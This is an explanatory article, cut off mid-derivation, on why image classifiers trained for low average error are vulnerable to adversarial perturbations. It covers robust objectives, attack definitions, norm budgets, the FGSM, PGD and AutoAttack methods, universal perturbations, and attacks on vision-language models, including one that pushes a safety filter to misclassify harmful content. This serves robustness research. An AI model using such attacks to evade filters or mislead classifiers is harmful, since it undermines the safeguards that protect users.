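# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: why training for low average error leaves models open to tiny input changes

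## Empirical risk minimisation and what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but that a trained classifier gets wrong. Most research on the subject concerns neural networks that recognise objects in images. A network may label a photograph of a dog correctly but label a slightly altered copy as a ship.

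In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) trace the term "adversarial examples" to work on deep networks by Szegedy and colleagues around 2014. Attacks on classifiers are older than the term. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing emails, and attacks in that early literature could change every character of a message. The image results stood out because tiny changes were enough to fool the classifier.

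Researchers still disagree about why tiny input changes can fool image classifiers. Some attribute it to the combined effect of thousands of small changes, others to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the patterns in photographs, or the way networks store what they learn. The disagreement is largely about whether the tiny changes carry real information about the data, and whether anyone can build an image classifier that resists them. All the explanations start from the same training procedure, in which engineers choose the model with the lowest average loss on a set of labelled images.

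### Training for low average loss

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The image is then a vector $x$, a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes such a vector and returns one of $k$ labels. In a neural network, $f$ is a chain of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to those sums. Training adjusts the weights, which are the network's parameters and are written $\theta$.

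Adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ requires a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how bad the network's output on $x$ is when the correct label is $y$. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It has no useful slope for an algorithm to follow, so engineers usually train networks on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

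The framework that connects this score to performance on new images is due to Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Inputs arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a "supervisor" attaches a label to each, and the learning machine has to pick one function from a given set. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, now often called the population risk:

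$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)].$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the distribution $D$. Vapnik's principle of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) replaces it with the average over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i),$$

and takes the parameters that make this average smallest, in the expectation that they also bring the population risk close to its minimum. The expectation needs a justification, and Vapnik gives the exact condition. ERM succeeds in the limit of unlimited data if and only if the empirical risk converges uniformly to the population risk, meaning that the largest gap between them, over all the functions the machine could have chosen, shrinks to zero. Image recognition was an early application. On handwritten digits from US mail, a five-layer network trained by ERM reached an error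 of 5.1%, against roughly 2.5% for people.

Every quantity in this argument is an average over $D$, so the population risk does not depend on the model's output at points to which $D$ assigns no probability, however close those points are to real images.

### What a test score guarantees

Engineers estimate the population risk by setting some labelled images aside and measuring the error on them after training. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, derive the accuracy of this estimate from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For a model fixed before anyone draws the $m$ test examples, and a loss between 0 and 1, the measured error lies within

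$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true error with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A classifier that scores 95% on such a test therefore has a true accuracy between about 93.6% and 96.4%, whatever its size and however its makers trained it. Comparing many models on one test set loosens the bound only slowly, since the number of models enters inside the logarithm. For a hundred models at once the margin is about 2 points.

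The guarantee holds only if the test images are independent of the model and come from the distribution on which the model will be used. Even a careful attempt to meet the second condition can fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) returned to the original image sources and repeated the original labelling procedures to build new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so years of tuning against the old test sets probably did not cause the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers generalised poorly to them.

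That happened without anyone trying to cause errors. An attacker who inspects a model and then chooses the inputs breaks both conditions, because the inputs depend on the model and no longer follow the distribution $D$. A classifier can score 95%, or even 100%, on the test set and still misclassify an input very close to each test image.

### Two rules with the same risk

A toy problem with two input coordinates illustrates the gap. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the input be $(y,\ 0.01y)$, so positive examples are all at (1, 0.01) and negative ones at (−1, −0.01). One rule predicts $y$ from the sign of the first coordinate, and another predicts it from the sign of the second. Both rules are right on every example from this distribution, so their empirical and population risks are zero and no test set drawn from it can distinguish them.

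Now consider an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.05. The first coordinate of a positive example can fall from 1 to 0.95, but the first-coordinate rule still gives the right label. The second coordinate can fall from 0.01 to −0.04, and the second-coordinate rule then gives the wrong label. The same holds for every input, positive or negative.

Even with a smooth loss, two classifiers can have the same average loss but differ in their robustness to small input changes. Suppose every positive example is (1, 0.01), every negative example is (−1, −0.01), and the loss depends only on the label and the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 100) both give a score of 1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones, so the loss is identical. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.05, the score of a positive example can drop to 0.95 with the weights (1, 0), and to −4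 with the weights (0, 100).

The example shows only that the training objective does not exclude the fragile rule. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, starting from zero weights, would not produce that rule here. It moves the weights along the direction (1, 0.01) and arrives at a rule that withstands input changes of up to about 0.99. An algorithm's tendency to reach one tied solution rather than another is called its implicit bias, which is much harder to work out for deep networks on real images.

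Ties of this kind are common outside toy problems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out data. If the pipeline selects only on that error, its choice among these predictors is arbitrary, even when one of them has the desired behaviour. They retrained production-grade systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed. Held-out performance stayed about the same, but performance on purpose-built stress tests varied between copies.

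*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests that underspecification could group adversarial robustness with other failures, such as reliance on shortcuts and sensitivity to shifts in the data. But D'Amour and colleagues treat variation as the sign of underspecification, so copies of a model that differ only in their seed should fail in different ways. A weakness that nearly all models trained on the same data share looks more like what they call a structural failure, in which low average error conflicts with the desired behaviour. Several explanations of adversarial examples disagree about which kind of failure they are.

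### Adversarial risk and the robust objective

To measure fragility one has to say how large a change the attacker may make. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest permitted size of the change $\delta$ in some stated measure of length. The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a natural input has an adversarial example within the budget:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \ne y\big].$$

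Robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under at least one permitted change. In the toy problem, with a budget of 0.05 per coordinate, it is 0 for the first-coordinate rule and 1 for the second-coordinate rule. With a budget of zero, it equals the ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is the complement, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

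According to the survey by Serban and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues originally looked for the smallest change that moves a correctly classified image to another label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. They set no budget, but the adversarial risk at $\varepsilon$ can be calculated from these smallest changes. It is the share of inputs whose smallest successful change is no larger than $\varepsilon$ (an input that is already misclassified needs no change). Averages of the smallest change can mislead, because a model may fail rarely but at a very small distance, or often but only near the edge of the budget. Bastani and colleagues, whose measures the survey also describes, separate how often a model has an adversarial example within the budget from how near those examples are on average.

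The adversary can also go straight into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observe that ERM has been very successful at finding classifiers with small population risk and often does not yield robust ones. They replace the population risk with

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

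a form that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximum finds the most damaging permitted change for each image separately, and the outer minimum looks for parameters that keep the loss low even so. If the loss is the zero-one loss, the inner maximum is 1 exactly when a permitted change produces a wrong label, so the expectation is the adversarial risk itself.

The robust objective takes the maximum loss over the permitted changes to each image, then averages over images. Training on images with random noise would average over the changes too, and that average can stay low even when a rare direction of change greatly increases the loss. The robust loss is never smaller than the population risk, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the permitted changes. A model with low robust loss is therefore also accurate in the ordinary sense, but the toy problem shows that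 an accurate model can have high robust loss. When the robust loss is close to zero, hardly any image has a permitted change that fools the model.

The inner maximum usually cannot be computed exactly for a deep network. Attack algorithms instead search for perturbed inputs with high loss, and adversarial training minimises the loss at the inputs they find. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower the measured value but cannot raise it.

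### Three definitions of a successful attack

The formulas above compare the model's answer on the altered image with the label of the original. That is a choice, and not everyone makes it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. Write $f$ for the classifier, $c$ for the function that gives the true label, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the altered one. The input $x'$ is then adversarial

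- under the changed-prediction definition, if $f(x') \ne f(x)$;
- under the error-region definition, if $f(x') \ne c(x')$;
- under the corrupted-instance definition, if $f(x') \ne c(x)$.

Szegedy and colleagues used the changed-prediction definition, which needs no true labels. The robust objective of Mądry and colleagues uses the corrupted-instance definition. Only the error-region definition requires the model to be wrong about the changed input itself, and Diochnos and colleagues prefer it for that reason.

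The three definitions coincide when the model classifies the original input correctly, so that $f(x) = c(x)$, and the perturbation does not change the true label, so that $c(x') = c(x)$. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and small perturbations, which makes the definitions almost interchangeable in experiments. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that error-region risk is usually not measurable, because altered images come without labels of their own. Benchmarks therefore generally assume that the original label still applies, which is the corrupted-instance definition.

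A perfect classifier, with $f = c$ everywhere, has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because it makes no errors. Under the other two definitions it may have many, wherever a natural input lies close to a true border between classes. A theorem that adversarial examples are unavoidable can therefore hold under one definition and be false under another. Theorems about the error region apply only to classifiers that make some mistakes.

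Diochnos and colleagues also found large numerical differences between these measures in a standard problem of learning theory. The inputs are random strings of bits, the true label is "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1, and the learner has to guess the list. Suppose the true list has ten bits and the learner's list has those ten plus forty extra ones. The learner is then wrong on only about one string in a thousand, because nearly all strings get a "no" from both lists. To change the learner's answer on a typical string, an attacker has to switch on every bit on the learner's list that is 0, about 25 of the fifty. To reach a string on which the learner is wrong, the attacker only has to switch on the bits of the true list that are 0, about five. The learned rule therefore looks robust by the changed-prediction and corrupted-instance measures but fragile by the error-region measure.

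In the two-coordinate toy problem, moving the positive example (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.04) changes the second-coordinate rule's answer, so the rule fails under the changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions. The error-region definition requires the true label of (1, −0.04), which the data cannot supply because no such point ever occurs. The second-coordinate rule is wrong there if the first coordinate determines the true label, but if the second coordinate does, the supposedly robust first-coordinate rule is wrong instead. Calling the second-coordinate rule "fragile" therefore assumes that the move did not change the true label, an assumption that for photographs rests on human eyesight.

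### Norms and budgets

Researchers usually make sure that a change does not matter by keeping it small. They measure its size with a norm, which turns a vector of changes into a single length. Serban and colleagues list three in common use. The L0 measure counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. All the inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image form the norm ball around it, and the attacker may choose any point in the ball that is also a legal image.

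The most common budget in research on small images is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Each pixel value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of its range. This restricts each value tightly and the image as a whole hardly at all, since every value may move at once. On a 32 by 32 colour image, a change that uses the full allowance everywhere has an L2 length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

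Changing three pixel values from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives about the same L2 norm, but the three-value change is about 32 times as large in the L-infinity norm. In a 224 by 224 image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2, because there are 49 times as many values. A perturbation budget is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and, for L2, the image size.

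### Why a norm is only a proxy for what people see

Ideally, the attacker would be allowed any change that leaves the picture showing the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, formalise this with a labelling oracle, a function that returns the label people would give an image or reports that the image shows nothing recognisable. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input on which the classifier and the oracle disagree. Since using the oracle means asking people about every candidate image, researchers instead require the change to have a small norm and assume that it leaves the correct label the same.

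Substituting a small norm for unchanged meaning goes wrong in both directions. Some harmless changes have a large norm, such as shifting a picture slightly sideways, which alters many pixel values. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites such spatial transformations as looking realistic despite large pixel distances. Other changes have a small norm but alter the meaning. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows a handwritten digit that is closer to digits of another class than to a noisy copy of itself under the L0, L1 (the sum of absolute changes) and L2 measures. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example with photographs, in which a change of L2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch clearly visible.

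Choosing a better distance does not easily solve the problem, because building one that matches the true labels is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

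The standard perturbation budget of 8/255 changes an image about as much as a slight crop does, as measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance on which 0 means identical. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the average distance was 0.067 for images perturbed at 8/255, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. The paper calls the perturbation small but does not claim that it is invisible. Larger budgets soon produce obvious distortions. In *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average distance rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

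Direct evidence from people comes from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). In that study 330 participants looked at photographs of birds, 50 each, and judged whether someone had tampered with them. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for. At 8/255 they spotted more than 80% of the perturbed images, and at 4/255 a majority. At the smallest budgets they did poorly. The same paper attacked ordinarily trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

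| L-infinity budget | Longest L2 change, 32 × 32 colour image | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18 network) | Accuracy on bird photographs (ResNet-50 network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 91.67% | 73.72% |
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 39.15% | 0.15% |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 6.46% | 0.00% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Changing pixel values in the bird photographs by a single step brought accuracy almost to zero, and people who were looking for the change mostly missed it. Ordinary networks therefore have adversarial examples even under a small perturbation budget and a strict notion of "no visible difference". People can also notice that a picture has been altered and still recognise the bird, and the participants who spotted the perturbations at 8/255 were not asked whether the species had changed.

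The proxy is less reliable when a model is already robust, because an attack on such a model may have to change what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) took a CIFAR-10 classifier with record robust accuracy and collected the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack succeeded at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions. By the paper's criterion, 727 were invalid because they either no longer showed anything clear or looked enough like an object of the wrong class to fool people too. The count is rough, since the panel was small and drawn from the team itself, but the corrupted-instance definition treats the classifier's outputs on those images as errors even though they may match what the images show.

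Tramèr and colleagues studied a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically certified, for 87% of test digits, to keep its answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel value. They then altered digits by hand within that limit to make people read a different number, and succeeded in 88% of attempts. The model agreed with human readers on 12% of the altered images, no better than chance. The certificate was still valid, because it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, even if the digit people saw had changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports similar attacks and recommends choosing the radius of the norm ball carefully, because if it is too large, a classifier can satisfy the robust objective only by ignoring differences that people use to tell the classes apart.

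## How adversarial perturbations are found, and the facts to be explained

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks by testing a common assumption in computer vision: a network that labels an image correctly should also favour the correct label at every point very close to that image. They looked for the nearest counterexample. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

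$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition, the "box constraint", keeps every pixel value in its legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they turned the demand for label $l$ into a penalty and minimised

$$c\,|r| + L(\theta, x+r, l)$$

inside the same box, with a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change counts against the loss, and they searched over $c$ for a small change that still produced the label $l$. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). For deep networks it is not, so an even smaller change may exist than the one the search returns.

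Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 greyscale handwritten digits, as well as AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They made AlexNet label photographs of different things as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. For digits, the paper defines distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, it equals about 1.7 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The digit classifiers needed changes roughly 10 to 20 times as large, from 0.058 to 0.14. The 0.14 was for a linear classifier trained with such a heavy penalty on its weights that it misread 20% of ordinary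 test digits.

It was puzzling that a network could classify new images well and yet misclassify slightly altered versions of almost all of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested as a possibility that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line although a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000 (leaving out the normalisation layers). This bound allows a tiny change to grow enormously, but it does not prove that any real image comes near that worst case.

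Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) reached a similar method through computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They used gradient descent to push a malicious input towards the legitimate side of a classifier while keeping it within a maximum distance of the original. In one example, they altered a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7. Their main target was malware in PDF files, where adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks initially seemed much more resistant, largely because their output was so flat that gradient descent had no slope to follow. The attack worked better once the researchers added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate ones.

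### Searching over the input

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the pixel values. Backpropagation, which computes how the loss changes with each weight, can also compute how it changes with each pixel value. An attacker who has the weights can therefore get the input gradient $\nabla_x L$ with about as much computation as one training step. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on a wrong label the attacker chooses.

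L-BFGS is slow because it needs many such gradients for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used only one:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. If the gradient at three pixel values is (0.2, −0.01, 0.5) and the budget is 8/255, the values change by +8/255, −8/255 and +8/255. The size of each gradient entry makes no difference because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel value separately. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from the view that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. If the response were exactly linear, no other change within the budget would raise the loss more.

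The single step was often enough to cause a misclassification. On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 produces a visible change but leaves the digits readable. At that budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

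$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed set. For the L-infinity norm, projection clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. The search usually starts from a random point in the norm ball. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

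A search like this could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can miss a misclassified point that lies within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value and can be far above it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

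One cause was the cross-entropy loss. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has nowhere to go. Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy with a ratio,

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

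where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Any scaling factor cancels. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 0.00% against a targeted version of the same attack with the new loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD, each with a different loss, that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the output scores and no gradients, so a flat loss does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored about 46 to 47% under PGD but 44.04% under AutoAttack.

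The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy is exact when it is 0%, because the true value cannot be lower. For a few networks, a mathematical certificate also gives a lower bound. One digit classifier in Croce and Hein's tests had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

### The adversarial training loop

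The same search can supply training data. In the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, each update of the network has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with the original labels.
4. Move the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.

The fourth step treats the perturbed images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

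The perturbations used in training have to be close to the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a digit network on an equal mix of clean and one-step adversarial images, recomputing the adversarial images as the weights changed. The error on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 91%. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, a network trained on one-step attacks learned to handle only the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained with PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

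### What an explanation has to account for

Ordinary training leaves image classifiers with almost no robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unmodified images and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 0% figure is exact because a stronger attack could not lower it. An explanation therefore has to cover nearly every image, not just a few hard cases near the border between classes.

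Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation barely raises the error rate. Szegedy and colleagues tested three small digit-classifying networks, which misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits and between 2.2% and 2.6% after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 was added. Adversarial changes of about that size made each network misclassify every digit. Noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits still left about half of them correctly classified.

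As Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues point out in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), a random change has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest successful one, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The factor is 28 for MNIST and about 390 for a 224 by 224 colour image. It is this large because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost parallel to any given boundary. This makes the contrast between random and adversarial changes less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the shortest successful change is so short.

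Perturbations also transfer between networks, though unevenly. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for the first network caused only 5.9% error in the second. When enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, they caused 43% error, while noise of that size caused 2.7%. Because the networks shared no training images, the weakness cannot come only from quirks of one training sample. But most of the minimal perturbations did not transfer, so part of the effect is specific to each network. Transfer to adversarially trained networks can be weaker. Perturbations made for a standard CIFAR-10 network reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 87.3% on clean images to 86.0%.

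A single perturbation can change a network's labels for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such "universal" perturbations by going through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they computed the smallest additional change that would, added it, and projected the sum back into the budget. With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255, the result changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet images, depending on the network. These rates use the changed-prediction definition, so they include images the network already misclassified. For one network, a perturbation built from only 500 images changed the labels of more than 30% of new ones, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no example in the set. A perturbation made for the network VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels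 on each of the five other networks tested.

A single universal perturbation moves most images out of their correct region, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of scattered pockets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest successful perturbations for many images and found that they mostly lay in a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from the leading 100 dimensions of that subspace changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space. Five universal perturbations for the same network were nearly at right angles to one another. When the researchers retrained a network on ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still worked on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

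The perturbations mostly look like noise to people, though the evidence comes largely from looking at pictures, since there is little to measure. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the best perturbation for their logistic regression on 3s and 7s, which is the sign of each weight, and judged that a person would not connect it with either digit. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a standard CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a class, and the resulting images still looked like noise. Universal perturbations are a partial exception because they have visible repeating patterns. Researchers disagree about whether a pattern that means nothing to a person can still carry information about the classes.

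Adversarial training makes networks only partly robust, and it often lowers their accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network still misclassified more than half of the images under attack. The loss of clean accuracy varies with the task. On MNIST, it fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest PGD attack at a budget of 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Any explanation that makes the loss of accuracy inevitable must also account for why there is little or no loss on digits.

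### Current vision models

Larger models and new training methods have not removed the weakness. CLIP learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs found on the internet, and it can classify images into categories described in words. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.00% on ImageNet and to an average of 2.69% over 15 datasets. Versions with added defences averaged between 37% and 44%. Undefended CLIP also averaged below 4% in an earlier test, reported in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025).

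Results for models that answer questions about pictures are harder to interpret. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD against LLaVA-1.5-13B, which uses CLIP's image encoder. At 8/255, its accuracy on 500 questions fell only from 87.4% to 79.0%. This small drop doesn't prove the model is robust, because it still scored 51.4% with a budget of 255/255, which allows any picture at all. Either many questions could be answered without the picture or the attack was weak. For a second model, Llama 3.2 Vision, accuracy was 33.0% at 8/255 and 36.2% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack at 16/255 must have missed more damaging changes within its budget. The model's clean score of 42.8% was also far below the 75.2% reported by its maker, Meta, probably because of the test set-up. Fox and colleagues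 also cite Meta's own tests of an image-and-text safety filter, where PGD at 8/255 did more damage, raising the rate of misclassified harmful content from 21% to 70%.

Targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer, work much better on some models than on others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), they succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets and about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. The low figure could reflect real resistance or an attack that suits that model badly, and we can't determine which from the success rate alone.

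Attackers do not have the weights of commercial models, so they rely on transfer. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes attacks prepared on ALBEF, a much older open model, and then used on small OpenAI models that had to say whether a picture and a caption matched. One established attack succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and 47% on GPT-5 mini. It altered the caption as well as the picture, so these rates overstate what changing the image alone would achieve. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples with altered images and ordinary questions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These examples were selected, so they show that the failure occurs in such models but not how often.

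## The view that many tiny input changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, and a linear function of very many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Nobody can see one of them change by a single step out of 255, but an attacker can change all of them at once. Earlier guesses had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

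### A linear score with many inputs

Take a classifier that computes the score $w\cdot x + b$ and answers according to its sign. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by $w\cdot\delta$. If each value may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every value the full distance, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The largest possible shift is therefore

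$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| .$$

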